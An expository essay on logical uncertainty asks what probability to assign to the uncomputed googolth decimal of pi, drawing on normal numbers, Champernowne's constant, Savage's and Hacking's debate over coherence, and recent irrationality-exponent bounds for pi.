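# What probability to give a digit of pi that nobody has computed

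## Normal numbers and what it means to ask for a digit's probability

The decimal digits of pi never end and never settle into a repeating cycle. Nobody knows whether the googolth digit, the one at position 10¹⁰⁰ after the decimal point, is a 7. Most people who had to give a probability would say one in ten, because there are ten digits and they see no reason to favour any of them. Philosophers call such a probability, read as a reasoner's degree of belief in a statement, a credence. Justifying a credence of one in ten here is harder than it looks. Bailey and Borwein (2014), in *Pi Day is upon us again and we still do not know*, point out that mathematicians cannot even say whether pi contains infinitely many 7s.

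An entry on logical uncertainty at LessWrong, an online forum, uses a close relative of the question, whether the googolth digit is odd. The example suits the purpose because it removes most of what muddies talk about probability. Over a coin toss people can argue about whether the coin is fair and whether anything settled the outcome beforehand. The definition of pi settles every one of its digits, and there is no hidden fact to go out and observe. Nor is a method lacking, since several well-known series would produce the digit in the end. Only time is short. The record in Live Science's *Pi has been calculated to trillions of digits* stands at 314 trillion digits, which took one server 110 days in 2025, and at that pace a googol digits would take something like 10⁸⁵ years. Anyone who is unsure about the digit is therefore unsure for a single reason, that the arithmetic is too long. (The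 usual axioms of probability, taken strictly, leave no room for doubt of this kind, which is a difficulty of its own.)

### Digit expansions and normality

Every real number x from 0 up to but not including 1 has a decimal expansion 0.d₁d₂d₃…, where each dᵢ is a digit from 0 to 9 and x is the sum of the terms dᵢ/10ⁱ. Some numbers have two expansions, such as 0.5, which is also 0.4999…. By convention, expansions that end in an endless run of 9s are excluded, so each number has exactly one. Replacing ten with any whole number b of at least 2 gives the expansion in base b, whose digits run from 0 to b − 1. Only digits after the point count here, so the first digit of pi is 1, not 3.

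In 1909 Émile Borel defined what it would mean for such digits to be evenly spread. A number is simply normal in base b if each of the b digits has limiting frequency 1/b, meaning that the digit's share of the first N places approaches 1/b as N grows. *The discrepancy of the Champernowne constant* (Becher and Graus, 2024) gives the example 0.0123456789 0123456789…, in which every digit has limiting frequency 1/10 but the block 11 never occurs. Normality is a stricter condition. A number is normal in base b if, for every length k, every block of k digits occurs with limiting frequency b⁻ᵏ. In base 10, this means that each pair from 00 to 99 has limiting frequency 1/100 and each triple has limiting frequency 1/1000. A number is absolutely normal if it is normal in every base from 2 upwards.

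Whether a number is simply normal can depend on the base. Weitz (2021), in *Hausdorff's forgotten proof that almost all numbers are normal*, gives the example of one third. In decimal it is 0.333…, where every digit after the point is 3, so it is not simply normal. In binary it is 0.010101…, which is simply normal because 0 and 1 appear equally often, but not normal because the blocks 00 and 11 never appear.

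All these definitions concern limits, which do not depend on any finite stretch of digits. Eight of pi's first fifty decimals are 3s, where an even spread would give five, but no such count can contradict normality outright. Changing the first trillion digits of a normal number would leave it normal. As *On preservation of normality and determinism under arithmetic operations* (2025) notes in passing, the statistical properties of a digit sequence do not depend on any finite collection of its digits. Whether pi is normal therefore does not depend on its googolth digit.

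### Borel's theorem

Borel's main result was that almost all real numbers are absolutely normal. Seiller and Simonsen (2020), in *Agafonov's Proof of Agafonov's Theorem*, also state this as a probability of 1 that a number is absolutely normal. Almost all numbers have a property when the numbers without it form a null set. A set is null if, for any positive length, however small, some list of intervals with no more than that total length covers the set.

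Weitz proves the theorem by extending a short argument that Felix Hausdorff published in 1914. Fix a digit, say 7. The numbers between 0 and 1 that open with a given string of n digits fill an interval of length 10⁻ⁿ, so one can measure a set of numbers by counting opening strings. Now collect all the numbers whose share of 7s in the first n places misses one tenth by at least some margin ε. Weitz shows that this set has total length at most D/(ε⁴n²), where D is a constant. Since the sum of 1/n² over all n converges, its tail from a late enough n onwards is as small as one likes, and the numbers that miss by ε infinitely often must form a null set. What remains is bookkeeping. A countable union of null sets is again null, and countably many choices of margin, digit, block length and base cover every way of failing to be normal. (Borel's own proof fared worse. Weitz passes on the verdict of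 the probabilist Joseph Doob that it was "unmendably faulty".)

In this argument, the number is random. If we draw a number uniformly from the interval, the chance that its googolth digit is a 7 is exactly one in ten, because the numbers with a 7 in that place fill one tenth of the interval. This calculation doesn't require Borel's theorem. But it doesn't apply directly to pi, because pi wasn't drawn at random.

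Borel's proof that the exceptions have total length zero does not help much with pi, because the computable numbers also have total length zero. A number is computable if some program could print its digits one after another, and pi, e and the square root of 2 are all computable. Every program is a finite string of symbols, so the computable numbers form a countable set, and every countable set has length zero. Borel's proof therefore leaves open the possibility that every computable number is an exception. *A constructive Borel-Cantelli Lemma. Constructing orbits with required statistical properties* (2007) rules this out with a proof that every stretch of the interval, however short, contains computable numbers that are absolutely normal. That proof does not show that pi is one of them, and nobody has proved pi normal in any base.

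### Why normality and a credence of one in ten are different things

Even a proof that pi is normal in base 10 would not fix the credence for its googolth digit, as an example from 1933 shows. David Champernowne wrote the whole numbers in order after a decimal point, 0.123456789101112131415…, and proved that the result is normal in base 10.

We can find any digit of Champernowne's constant, 0.123456789101112..., by counting places. The one-digit numbers take up 9 places, the two-digit numbers 180, the three-digit numbers 2,700, the four-digit numbers 36,000 and the five-digit numbers 450,000, for a total of 488,889. Six-digit numbers fill the remaining 511,111 places up to the millionth, which is enough for 85,185 complete numbers and one more digit. The complete numbers run from 100,000 to 185,184, so the millionth digit is the first digit of 185,185, which is 1.

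The same method gives the googolth digit. The numbers of up to n digits fill n·10ⁿ − (10ⁿ − 1)/9 places, a formula that Becher and Graus also use. For n = 98 this is about 98 per cent of a googol, so the googolth place falls among the 99-digit numbers. Dividing the remaining places by 99 shows that it is the 46th digit of a number that consists of a 1 followed by the block 021324354657687991, repeated and cut off at the 99th digit. That digit is the ninth in the block's third appearance, a 4. Champernowne's number is therefore proved normal, yet anyone with a sheet of paper can work out its digit at the position in the opening question, and should give a 7 no credence. Bailey and Borwein call normality a "poor surrogate for randomness" and use Champernowne's numbers as their example.

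The digits of a normal number can also stay far from their limiting frequencies over a long initial stretch. Of the first million digits of Champernowne's number, 179,810 are 1s, because the millionth place falls partway through the six-digit numbers that begin with 1. A digit picked at random from that million is therefore a 1 about 18 per cent of the time, nearly twice the limiting frequency of 10 per cent. Becher and Graus prove that the unevenness in the first N digits of this number shrinks only at the rate 1/log N, far more slowly than in almost every other number.

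We can also alter a normal number to give it a chosen googolth digit while keeping it normal. Suppose we replace the digits at positions 10, 100, 1,000 and so on with 7s in any number that is normal in base 10. This changes at most six of the first million digits, and at most log₁₀ N of the first N. Each changed digit belongs to at most k blocks of length k, so the count of any such block changes by at most k·log₁₀ N. Divided by N, this change tends to zero, so the limiting frequencies stay the same. *Destruction of CPE-normality along deterministic sequences* (2022) uses the general rule that a normal sequence remains normal after any changes to a set of positions whose share of the first N places tends to zero. The altered number is therefore normal, and its googolth digit is 7 because a googol is a power of ten. If we used 3s instead, the number would still be normal, but its googolth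 digit would be 3.

A credence of one in ten can also be reasonable for a number that isn't normal. Someone asked on the spot whether the googolth decimal of 13,717,421/1,111,111,111 is a 7 may know that the number isn't normal, because the decimals of every fraction end up repeating. With no time to divide, one in ten is still a sensible reply. A dozen steps of long division would show that the fraction is the repeating decimal 0.0123456789 0123456789… from earlier, and since a googol is a multiple of ten, the digit in that place is a 9.

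People easily confuse a digit's long-run frequency with the probability that it appears in a particular place, because both come out as ten per cent. The explanation of normality on pi2e.ch, a website that presents one of the long computations of pi, is that all the digits "occur with a probability of 10%". This is harmless as a remark about long-run frequency, but it does not follow from the definition of normality as a remark about one digit in one place.

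A forecaster with a fixed amount of memory gains no long-run advantage in predicting the digits of a normal number. Seiller and Simonsen reconstruct a theorem of the Russian mathematician Agafonov that shows this for binary sequences. It concerns finite automata, machines with a fixed number of internal states, that read the digits one by one and decide before each new digit whether to select it. A sequence is normal exactly when every such machine that goes on selecting forever selects 0s and 1s in equal proportions in the limit. A forecaster whose memory can grow can do better on some normal numbers. Such a forecaster can keep count of the places, work out Champernowne's digits, and expect a 7 at position 10,000 of the doctored number. Whether a digit looks like a one-in-ten chance therefore depends on the forecaster and the resources available.

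### What the question has to fix

The question "What is the probability that this digit is a 7?" has a definite answer only if we specify the constant, the base, the digit's position, how that position was chosen, and how much computing the reasoner can do.

The constant matters because a digit at the same place should get a different probability in pi than in Champernowne's number. The base matters too. Binary has no 7, and in base 16 an even share would give a 7 a probability of one in sixteen. In base 100, where the digits of pi run 3, 14, 15, 92, a 7 stands for the decimal pair 07. The base also affects what we can find out, because a formula gives remote digits of pi in base 16 without the earlier ones.

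A digit's position depends on where the count starts. Counting from the leading 3 of pi rather than the first decimal shifts the googolth digit by one place, so the question is about a different digit. The position must also lie beyond the prefix, the digits that somebody has already computed, because otherwise the digit can be looked up. The thirteenth decimal of pi, for example, is 7, and anyone who checks should be certain of it.

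People easily forget that the probability also depends on how the position was chosen. If someone draws it at random from the first million decimals, the probability of a 7 is the share of 7s among them. If the number is normal, this probability approaches one in ten as the range of the draw grows. But if someone with a table of the digits proposes a position and offers a bet on it, the choice may carry information. In the extreme case, the description of the position contains the answer. "The first 7 after the quadrillionth decimal" is a 7 if there is one, which for pi seems overwhelmingly likely but is unproved. The googolth place avoids this problem because its appeal is its round name, and whoever first proposed it could not have looked up the digit. Roundness would matter a great deal for the doctored number with its planted 7s, but nobody knows of any link between powers of ten and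 the digits of pi at those positions.

The remaining factor is how much the reasoner can compute. A bounded reasoner has limited time and memory and has not worked out every consequence of what it knows, so its credence about a digit can properly change as it calculates, even without new information from outside. For the fraction above, the change from one in ten to zero takes a minute or two. Champernowne's googolth digit takes about half a page of working. Nobody has enough time and memory to calculate the googolth digit of pi, so two people with very different computers are, as far as anybody knows, in the same position.

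The opening question is about the base-10 digit of pi at place 10¹⁰⁰, counting from the first decimal. Someone chose that place without knowing which digit is there. The person answering can run any computation that is feasible today, but none that takes close to a googol steps.

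## Whether a fixed digit can have a probability between zero and one

Under the standard axioms of probability, it is a mistake to give any particular value of the googolth digit of pi a probability strictly between 0 and 1, even though one in ten seems like a modest estimate.

### Why the axioms leave only 0 and 1

Leonard Savage's *Difficulties in the theory of personal probability* (1967) restates his theory and then lists what troubled him about it. The theory concerns a person who chooses among acts with uncertain results. A state of the world is, informally, a possible list of answers to every question that might matter to the choice, and an event is a set of states. The person's preferences among bets fix a number for each event. 園 (2001), in *サヴェジ氏が指摘している個人的確率に関する幾つかの難点について*, a Japanese commentary on the paper, quotes Savage's three conditions on these numbers. The first is that an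 event the person considers more probable gets a higher number. The second is that if two events cannot both happen, the number for "one or the other" is the sum of their numbers. The third, which Savage introduced as "last, and distinctly least", is that the set of all states gets the number one.

The probability axioms require the claim that the googolth decimal of pi is a 7 to have probability 0 or 1, because pi is the same in every state of the world. If the claim is true, it holds in every state, so the event is the set of all states and has probability 1. If it is false, it holds in none, so the event is the empty set, which has probability 0 because combining it with any other event leaves that event unchanged. *Rates of Incoherence and IP Theory (again!)* (Seidenfeld, Schervish and Kadane, 2019) uses the example of the sixth decimal of pi, which is 2 in every state. Anyone who spreads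 probability over several digits for that decimal violates the axioms, even if the spread looks sensible.

If A implies B, then B holds in every state in which A holds, so by additivity B cannot have a lower probability than A. Anyone who is certain of the axioms of arithmetic and the definition of pi must therefore be certain of every digit. Philosophers use the term "logical omniscience" for the ideal of giving probability 1 to every logical truth, which no person or computer comes close to meeting.

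### The sure loss

The usual argument for obeying the axioms uses a betting game that the mathematician Bruno de Finetti devised. In the version that Seidenfeld and colleagues use, a Bookie names a price p for a ticket that pays X, which here is $1 if the digit is a 7 and nothing otherwise. A Gambler then chooses a number α, and the Bookie must accept the payoff α(X − p). If α is positive, the Bookie buys α tickets at price p, and if it is negative, the Bookie sells |α| tickets at that price. The Bookie's prices are incoherent if some finite set of stakes guarantees the Gambler a gain in every state. De Finetti proved that prices are coherent exactly when a single probability distribution yields all of them as expected values.

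The thirteenth decimal of pi is 7. Suppose a bookie who has not looked it up sells, for ten cents, a ticket that pays $1 if the digit is 7. A gambler who knows the digit buys the ticket, and the bookie loses 90 cents in every possible state. Had the digit been 4, the gambler would instead have sold the bookie a worthless ticket on 7 for ten cents. If the bookie is willing to buy or sell a ticket on any of the ten digits for ten cents, the gambler can buy the winning ticket and sell the nine losing ones, for a total gain of $1.80.

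A gambler who doesn't know the digit can't guarantee a profit against a Bookie who values every ticket at ten cents, because the full set of ten tickets costs $1 and pays exactly $1. If the Bookie valued every ticket at 12 cents, anyone could sell the Bookie the full set for $1.20 and pay out $1, without knowing anything about pi. To exploit the ten-cent price, the gambler has to know something about the digit. Nobody knows anything that would help with the googolth digit, so bets that guarantee the Bookie a loss exist, but nobody can identify them.

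A gambler who has peeked at a coin after it landed can also beat a seller who charges 50 cents for a ticket on heads, and nobody calls that seller irrational. De Finetti's definition treats the coin and the digit differently because the coin shows tails in some state, where the ticket on heads loses, whereas pi has the same digits in every state. But the seller can't use that difference, because in both cases the fact is settled, the seller does not know it, and somebody else might.

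Setting separate prices for buying and selling doesn't prevent a sure loss either. Seidenfeld and colleagues let the Bookie name a maximum price for buying and a higher minimum price for selling, with no obligation to trade in between. A Bookie who buys at 5 cents and sells at 15 is still certain to lose to a gambler who knows the digit, either 5 cents by buying a losing bet or 85 cents by selling a winning one. The Bookie can avoid this only by buying at nothing and selling at a dollar, which amounts to refusing to bet.

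### Savage's problem and Hacking's answer

Savage recognized this problem and thought it counted against demanding full compliance with the theory. To comply fully, a person who had to bet on a remote digit of pi would have to compute it, even if the computation cost more than the prize. He called some departures from the theory "inevitable, and some even laudable". He asked whether the theory could be amended to allow for the cost of thinking. He was inclined to expect a paradox but could not demonstrate one.

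One reason for that suspicion is a regress. To decide whether a digit is worth computing, a person has to estimate the value of computing it, but making that estimate also takes effort, so the person has to decide whether the estimate is worth making, and so on. MacFie (2017), in *Plausibility and probability in deductive reasoning*, encounters a similar regress and stops it by assuming that the analyst who studies a bounded reasoner does not share the reasoner's limits.

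Savage therefore kept the axioms and gave up the idea that a sensible person always obeys them. This makes his theory awkward to use as he intended, as a standard by which a person can "police his own potential decisions for incoherency". Someone who gives a 7 a probability of one in ten can see at once that she has violated the axioms, since she knows that the right number is 0 or 1. But she can't correct it, because she doesn't know which. If she picked a digit blindly and gave it probability 1, she would satisfy the axioms only if her guess were right. She would also be willing to pay up to a dollar for a ticket on that digit, though as far as she can tell it is no better than the other nine.

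Hacking replied to Savage in a paper of the same year, *Slightly More Realistic Personal Probability*. He noted that the problem is entirely general and not specific to pi. His remedy was to hold a person only to the implications she has recognised. For the googolth digit, ten possibilities then remain open to her. She has recognised that exactly one of them holds, so her ten credences must sum to 1, and assigning one tenth to each is permissible. If she computed the digit, she would rule out nine possibilities and her credence in the tenth would go to 1, much as it would if she looked at a coin. Savage's own description of a state as a *possible* list of answers fits this reading well enough, provided that "possible" means possible as far as the person can tell.

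Seidenfeld and colleagues ask what still distinguishes coherent from incoherent prices if the person decides what counts as possible. Suppose a man pays 60 cents for a ticket that pays $1 if the digit is 7, and another 60 cents for a ticket that pays $1 if it is not. He is certain to lose 20 cents. But if he never noticed that exactly one of the tickets must win, his prices still count as coherent under Hacking's rule.

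A defender can answer that the rule applies to a person once somebody points out the blunder to him, which takes one sentence. That seems right for blunders with short explanations. The drawback is that coherence then depends on the person and the moment, and somebody can escape criticism by not thinking.

### Limiting the sentences

Gaifman (2004), in *Reasoning with Limited Resources and Assigning Probabilities to Arithmetical Statements*, restricts which sentences the reasoner assigns probabilities to and which deductions constrain those probabilities. For the googolth digit of pi, the sentences could be the ten claims that the digit is 0, that it is 1, and so on up to 9, plus everything that can be built from them using "and", "or" and "not". Since exactly one of the ten is true, there are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 distinct claims, one for each set of digits. Giving each digit a probability of one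 tenth determines consistent probabilities for all 1,024, including one half for "the digit is odd" and three tenths for "the digit is 0, 1 or 2". No contradiction appears, because the calculation that would determine the digit uses sentences outside the set.

A probability of this kind belongs to a claim within a chosen set of sentences, and it may have to change if the set does. For the sixth decimal of pi, a credence of one tenth in each digit is coherent if the set contains only the ten claims about that digit. But 355/113 is 3.14159292…, and it exceeds pi by less than three ten-millionths. Together these facts place pi between 3.14159262 and 3.14159293, and every number in that range has a 2 as its sixth decimal. If the set contains both facts and the reasoner may draw the inference, the credence for 2 has to be 1.

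Other authors set different limits on the logic a reasoner must respect. In 1983, Daniel Garber required only the logic of "and", "or" and "not", and did not analyse the inner content of mathematical claims. De Finetti let a person price two tickets, and therefore the pair together, without committing to a price for a ticket that pays only if both win. Seidenfeld and colleagues object that real uncertainty about mathematics does not follow any of these limits.

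Even Garber's modest logic can require more steps than a reasoner can carry out. A truth table for a claim with 300 unanalysed parts has more rows than there are atoms in the observable universe. A digit calculation can also be written entirely in "and", "or" and "not", as claims about single bits in a computer's memory, and this simple logic would settle the digit if the reasoner could follow it far enough. The reasoner remains uncertain about the digit because the working is long, whichever logic it uses. Seidenfeld and colleagues add that none of these proposals includes a decision theory, so a reasoner with the modified probabilities still lacks a rule for acting on them.

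They also examine a trick borrowed from the statistician I. J. Good, who imagined a "Statistician's Stooge", an assistant who sees all the evidence and passes on only what the statistician asks for. If a point lands at random inside a circle, the chance that it falls within an inscribed square is 2/π. A statistician who knows pi only as 3.14159 can't work out this chance beyond 0.6366. Not knowing the next digit of pi therefore leaves her uncertain about an ordinary geometrical chance, and she can't say whether a bet at a price of 0.63662 favours her.

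The Stooge tells her only that a point has an unknown chance θ of landing in some region, draws 10¹⁶ points, and reports that a fraction 0.63661977236 of them landed inside. If she began by treating every value of θ as equally likely, she is now more than 99.9 per cent sure that θ lies between 0.63661971 and 0.63661990. The Stooge, who knows that θ is 2/π, converts this into the same confidence that the sixth decimal of pi is 2.

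She has obeyed the axioms because θ was an ordinary unknown quantity to her, but this was possible only because she didn't know that the region was an inscribed square. Seidenfeld and colleagues ask how she could state what she knows about pi precisely enough for the Stooge to find a suitable substitute quantity. The method is also impractical for remote digits. Sampling error shrinks with the square root of the number of draws, so each further decimal needs about a hundred times as many draws.

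### Degrees of incoherence

Seidenfeld and colleagues prefer to admit that one in ten is incoherent and measure how incoherent it is. They start by observing that rounding a coherent set of probabilities can make it incoherent, and that rounding to ten decimal places is surely a smaller fault than rounding to two. Their measure divides the guaranteed loss by a sum that reflects the size of the bets. The Bookie who buys all ten tickets at 12 cents each pays $1.20 and gets back $1, so he loses 20 cents, which is one sixth of what he put at risk.

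Dividing by the amount at risk doesn't work for a claim about a single digit. A person who pays anything for a worthless ticket loses everything she risked, so the rate is 100 per cent whether she paid one cent or fifty. The three therefore divide by the size of the stake when measuring failures of logical omniscience. The degree of incoherence is then the distance between the credence and the claim's truth value, which is 1 if the claim is true and 0 if it is false. A credence of one tenth that the digit is 7 is off by 0.9 if it is 7 and by 0.1 if it is not.

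This measure doesn't single out one tenth. Someone limiting the worst case on a single claim would choose one half, which is off by 0.5 either way. MacFie makes the same observation about scoring rules, which are formulas that grade a forecast against the outcome. Judged by the worst case, one half is the best answer to every yes-or-no problem that the reasoner cannot solve exactly. But one half on each of ten digits adds up to 5, and anybody can exploit that. If the ten credences must sum to 1, equal shares do limit the worst case. The gap on the true digit is then 0.9, and under any unequal division it would be larger if the true digit were the one with the smallest share.

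The measure is more useful for setting new prices when the existing ones are incoherent. Suppose a Bookie divides the ten digits into three groups and prices them at 20, 30 and 40 cents, which add up to ten cents less than a dollar. Someone asks for a bet on the third group against the first that is called off if the digit falls in the second. The usual formula for conditional probability gives a price of 40/(20 + 40), about 67 cents. Seidenfeld and colleagues prove that this price does not raise the Bookie's rate of loss, so the formula is worth using even for someone who is already incoherent.

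They prove something similar about learning. If a person starts with a smooth but possibly incoherent opinion about θ and updates it by Bayes's rule after each draw, her opinion will almost surely converge on the true value, and its incoherence will shrink to zero. The theorem doesn't need a Stooge to hide anything, though it does require coherent probabilities for the data given each value of θ. Random points in a circle meet that requirement, but reaching the googolth digit would take about 10 to the power 2 × 10¹⁰⁰ draws. The person therefore has no data on that digit, and her probability of one in ten stays as incoherent as it was.

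MacFie doubts that anyone can judge how good a credence is for one isolated mathematical question, since the best answer is simply the truth. Limited computing power doesn't rule that answer out. One of the ten one-line programs "print 0" through "print 9" gives the googolth digit correctly with almost no computation, but the reasoner has no way to tell which.

MacFie therefore grades whole methods over a class of questions, with a fixed amount of computation, and treats the resulting credences as conditional on that amount, as ordinary probabilities are conditional on information. The credence for the googolth digit depends on the class chosen for the question, and MacFie admits that this choice is partly subjective. Logical induction also grades a whole process, by whether an efficient trader could exploit it.

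Claims about a particular digit of pi at least suit the betting interpretation of probability, because a finite calculation would settle every bet. Kurt Gödel's example of a probable mathematical statement was that, for every n, some digit other than 0 lies between the nth and the n²th decimals of pi. But MacFie notes that this statement may have neither a proof nor a refutation, in which case nobody could ever settle a bet on it.

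### The explosion argument

The entry at LessWrong contains an argument that doubt about a digit leads straight to absurdity. Let P be the actual parity of the googolth digit, odd or even, and let Q be the other one. A person who has no idea which is which gives Q a credence of one half. But Q is false, and by the principle of explosion a false statement of this kind implies everything, including that she will win $1 billion. She should therefore value a bet on the digit at half a billion dollars or more. (The entry multiplies by $1,000,000 at this step, evidently a slip for the billion.)

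The argument relies on the rule that whatever follows from a claim is at least as probable as the claim. A bounded reasoner can apply this rule only after establishing that one claim follows from the other. If W is the claim of winning the billion, then "Q implies W", in the sense the argument needs, means that either Q is false or W is true. Someone who gives Q a probability of one half and W a probability near zero gives this implication a probability of about one half.

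Two claims with credences a and b are both true with a probability of at least a + b − 1. She can therefore infer from Q and "Q implies W" that W has a probability of at least 0.5 + 0.5 − 1, which is zero. The bound is also zero for the claim that the digit is a 7 (0.1 + 0.9 − 1), and for every other starting credence.

She can be certain that Q implies W only if she is certain that Q is false, and she would have to compute the digit to know that. The definition of Q makes this easy to miss. If Q is described as "the parity that the digit does not have", it is false by definition, and she should give it zero credence. If it is described as "odd" or "even", she should give it a credence of one half, but then she doesn't know that it is false. The argument combines the credence of one half from the second description with the falsehood from the first.

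Nothing goes wrong if she computes the digit. She can derive a fact about prize money from a claim about pi only through a contradiction, which disproves the claim. Her credence in the claim therefore drops to 0 as soon as the implication becomes certain. A logically omniscient reasoner also avoids the problem, because it gave Q no credence from the start. The half-billion appears only for a reasoner that accepts every implication of a false digit claim while still being unsure whether the claim is false. This favours Hacking's rule, under which an implication constrains a reasoner only once the reasoner has recognised it.

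### Cheap and costly constraints

A bounded reasoner who can't respect every logical consequence can still respect many of them. For example, the ten credences for a decimal digit have to sum to 1, which takes only nine additions to check, and the credence for "odd" has to equal the sum of the credences for 1, 3, 5, 7 and 9.

Some checks across bases are just as easy. A hexadecimal digit (base 16) is a block of four binary digits, with 7 written as 0111, so the credence that the leading bit is 0 must equal the sum of the credences for the hexadecimal digits 0 to 7. If each hexadecimal digit gets one sixteenth, the credence that any given bit is 0 is one half. Somebody who keeps the ten-cent price from decimal and buys a ticket on each of the sixteen digits pays $1.60 for a certain $1. In base 100, the digit at place 5 × 10⁹⁹ contains the googolth decimal digit as its second decimal digit,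 so the credence that the googolth digit is a 7 must equal the total for 07, 17, 27 and so on up to 97.

Proofs also constrain credences in digits that nobody has computed. Two different series for pi must produce the same googolth digit, so someone who has followed the proof that both equal pi should give "the first series yields a 7" and "the second series yields a 7" the same credence.

Converting pi from hexadecimal to decimal as far as its googolth decimal digit requires roughly the first 8.3 × 10⁹⁹ hexadecimal digits. Making one's credences about the hexadecimal and decimal digits agree across that conversion amounts to computing the googolth decimal digit.

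However, the limit has to apply to the total amount of checking, not just to the difficulty of each check. A long calculation consists of small additions and carries that a child could verify one at a time, and a reasoner who respected every one of them would have computed the digit. MacFie limits the total by fixing a budget and asking for the best method within it. A minute with pen and paper is enough to find the sixth decimal from 355/113. The record computation gives the first 314 trillion places, but no feasible budget is enough to reach the googolth.

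The constraints that a person can check with limited computation still permit very different credences. Someone who gives 7 a credence of 0.55 and every other digit 0.05 has credences that sum to 1, and can meet the other constraints by adjusting related credences to match. So can someone who is certain that the digit is 7. Giving every digit a credence of 0.1 limits how badly a person can do in the worst case, but that matters most to someone who has no reason to favour any particular digit. Whether anyone has such a reason depends on what mathematicians have proved about pi.

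## Checking what has been proved about pi, e and the square root of 2

There is no known proof that pi, e or the square root of 2 is normal in any base. Existing theorems about their digits are too weak to show that another 7 appears in pi after the 314 trillion decimals already computed.

### Normality at the end of 2026

Nearly all mathematicians expect pi, e and √2 to be normal. *Every Fifth Real Number is Evil* (2025) describes this as "universally believed" and adds that "no one has any clue how to prove it". Mathematicians expect the same of every irrational algebraic number, meaning every irrational root of a polynomial with whole-number coefficients (√2 is a root of x² − 2), and of most familiar constants that are not algebraic, including pi and e. According to *Ternary Digits of Powers of Two* (2025), nobody had proved any of these numbers normal in even one base. *On Normality Preserving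 Operations* (September 2026) still called the question for √2, e and pi "a formidable problem".

On 6 October 2026, in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, the AI company OpenAI announced a large set of results from an unreleased model. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026), in *On mass-produced math*, count 722 papers on 372 open problems. One of the manuscripts concerns how closely fractions can approximate pi, which bears on its digits but falls well short of proving pi normal. Three more results followed on 26 October in *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding*, but none concerns pi, e or the square root of 2. No claim to have proved any of the three normal had attracted attention by December 2026, though with so many manuscripts appearing, one could go unnoticed for a while.

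D. D. Wall proved that multiplying a normal number by any nonzero fraction gives another normal number, so a proof that pi is normal would also show that 2π, π/4 and many other numbers are normal.

### What irrationality excludes

If a number's decimal expansion eventually repeats the same block forever, the number is a fraction. The Greeks knew that √2 is not a fraction, Leonhard Euler proved the same for e in 1737, and Johann Lambert proved it for pi in 1761, so none of the three expansions ever repeats in this way.

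Pi, e and the square root of 2 are irrational, so at least two digits appear infinitely often in the decimal expansion of each. If only one did, the other nine would eventually stop appearing and the expansion would repeat that one digit forever, which would make the number rational. But the argument doesn't identify the two digits, and nobody has proved that there is a third, so the decimals of pi might all be 3s and 8s from the quadrillionth place onwards.

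### How long a run of zeros can be

More precise limits come from studying how closely fractions can approximate a number. Suppose the decimals of pi at places n + 1 to n + L are all 0. Cutting pi off at place n then gives a fraction with denominator 10ⁿ that falls short of pi by less than 10⁻⁽ⁿ⁺ᴸ⁾. A long run of zeros would make this fraction an unusually good approximation, so a theorem that limits how closely fractions can approximate pi also limits the length of the run.

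The usual measure is the irrationality exponent. *Irrationality exponent of π* (Cook, 2026) defines it as the supremum of the values ν for which infinitely many fractions p/q in lowest terms satisfy 0 < |x − p/q| < 1/q^ν. A fraction has exponent 1, an irrational number has exponent at least 2, and almost all real numbers have exponent exactly 2. Some have a larger exponent, such as Cahen's constant, which has exponent 3.

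If a number's irrationality exponent is at most μ, then for any ν above μ, only finitely many fractions p/q lie within 1/q^ν of it. Taking q = 10ⁿ shows that a run of L zeros after the first n decimal places has L < (ν − 1)n for all large enough n, so the limit on the run's length is a multiple of the number of decimal places before it.

Kurt Mahler first showed in 1953 that pi has a finite irrationality exponent, which he bounded at 42. *The irrationality measure of π* lists later improvements, including 20.6 in 1974 and about 19.89 in 1982. V. Kh. Salikhov obtained 7.606308, and Zeilberger and Zudilin (2020) varied his proof to reach the bound in their title, *The Irrationality Measure of Pi is at most 7.103205334137*. *The irrationality measure of π is at most 7.101862832357* (September 2026) adjusts their construction and lowers the bound by a little over 0.001.

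These recent bounds come from integrals whose values have the form a + bπ, where a and b are whole numbers after clearing denominators. The integral depends on a whole number k, and as k grows its value shrinks roughly like e^(−τk) while b grows roughly like e^(σk). For any fraction p/q, the number a + b(p/q) is a whole number divided by q, so unless it is zero its size is at least 1/q. If k is just large enough to bring |a + bπ| below 1/(2q), the difference between the two expressions, b·|π − p/q|, is at least 1/(2q). Since b is then about q^(σ/τ), the distance from p/q to pi is at least about 1/q^(1 + σ/τ). The exponent is therefore at most 1 + σ/τ, and a better bound needs an integral with a smaller ratio σ/τ. Much of the work is in keeping the cleared denominators small and making sure that a + b(p/q) is not zero.

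The bound of 7.102 means that a run of zeros starting after place n is shorter than about 6.102n digits, once n is large enough. After the trillionth decimal, this allows a run of about 6.1 trillion zeros. The longest run of zeros in a trillion random digits would typically be about 12 digits long.

The same limit applies to a run of 7s, because a decimal that ends in endless 7s is a fraction with denominator at most 9 × 10ⁿ. The limit is of little use for the googolth decimal, because it allows a run of 7s to begin at place 1.41 × 10⁹⁹ and reach the googolth place.

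### The claimed exponent of 2 for pi

OpenAI's manuscript on pi, dated 24 September 2026, claims to prove that the irrationality exponent of pi is exactly 2. Most people would have guessed this value, since almost all numbers have it. Two papers from October are in the same area. *Irrationality exponents of logarithms of positive rational numbers* (2026) cites the manuscript, and *Irrationality exponents of logarithmic numbers* (2026) comes with formally checked theorems about ratios between pi-like numbers and logarithms. The formal check doesn't cover the exponent of pi itself, so it leaves open whether the manuscript's proof is correct.

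The record of the whole release gives some idea of the risk. Leech and colleagues report that 42 per cent of the results came with a complete proof in Lean, a language that lets a computer verify every step. By 10 October, three proofs from the release had been withdrawn and fourteen others had needed repairs, which they regard as normal for frontier mathematics. Zeilberger and Zudilin also warn visitors to their page about an erroneous paper on this constant. Until specialists confirm the new argument, 7.103 is the safer figure because a journal has published it, and the September improvement barely changes it.

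Even an exponent of 2 would allow long runs. The limit on their length would fall from about 6.1n to just over n, so a row of 7s that started a little past place 5 × 10⁹⁹ could still include the googolth decimal.

Mathematicians have long known that e has exponent 2, because Euler found a regular pattern in its continued fraction. The pattern also gives a sharper limit, which is that a run of zeros after place n in e can be longer than n only by roughly the number of digits needed to write n. After the trillionth decimal, a run of zeros can therefore be at most about a dozen digits longer than a trillion.

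For √2, a short proof shows that a run of zeros after decimal place n is at most n digits long. Let p/10ⁿ be √2 cut off at place n. Then 2 − p²/10²ⁿ is positive and is a whole number divided by 10²ⁿ, so it is at least 1/10²ⁿ. It also equals (√2 − p/10ⁿ)(√2 + p/10ⁿ), and the second factor is less than 2.83. The error √2 − p/10ⁿ is therefore more than 1/(2.83 × 10²ⁿ), which limits the run to n zeros. This holds for every n, not only for large n.

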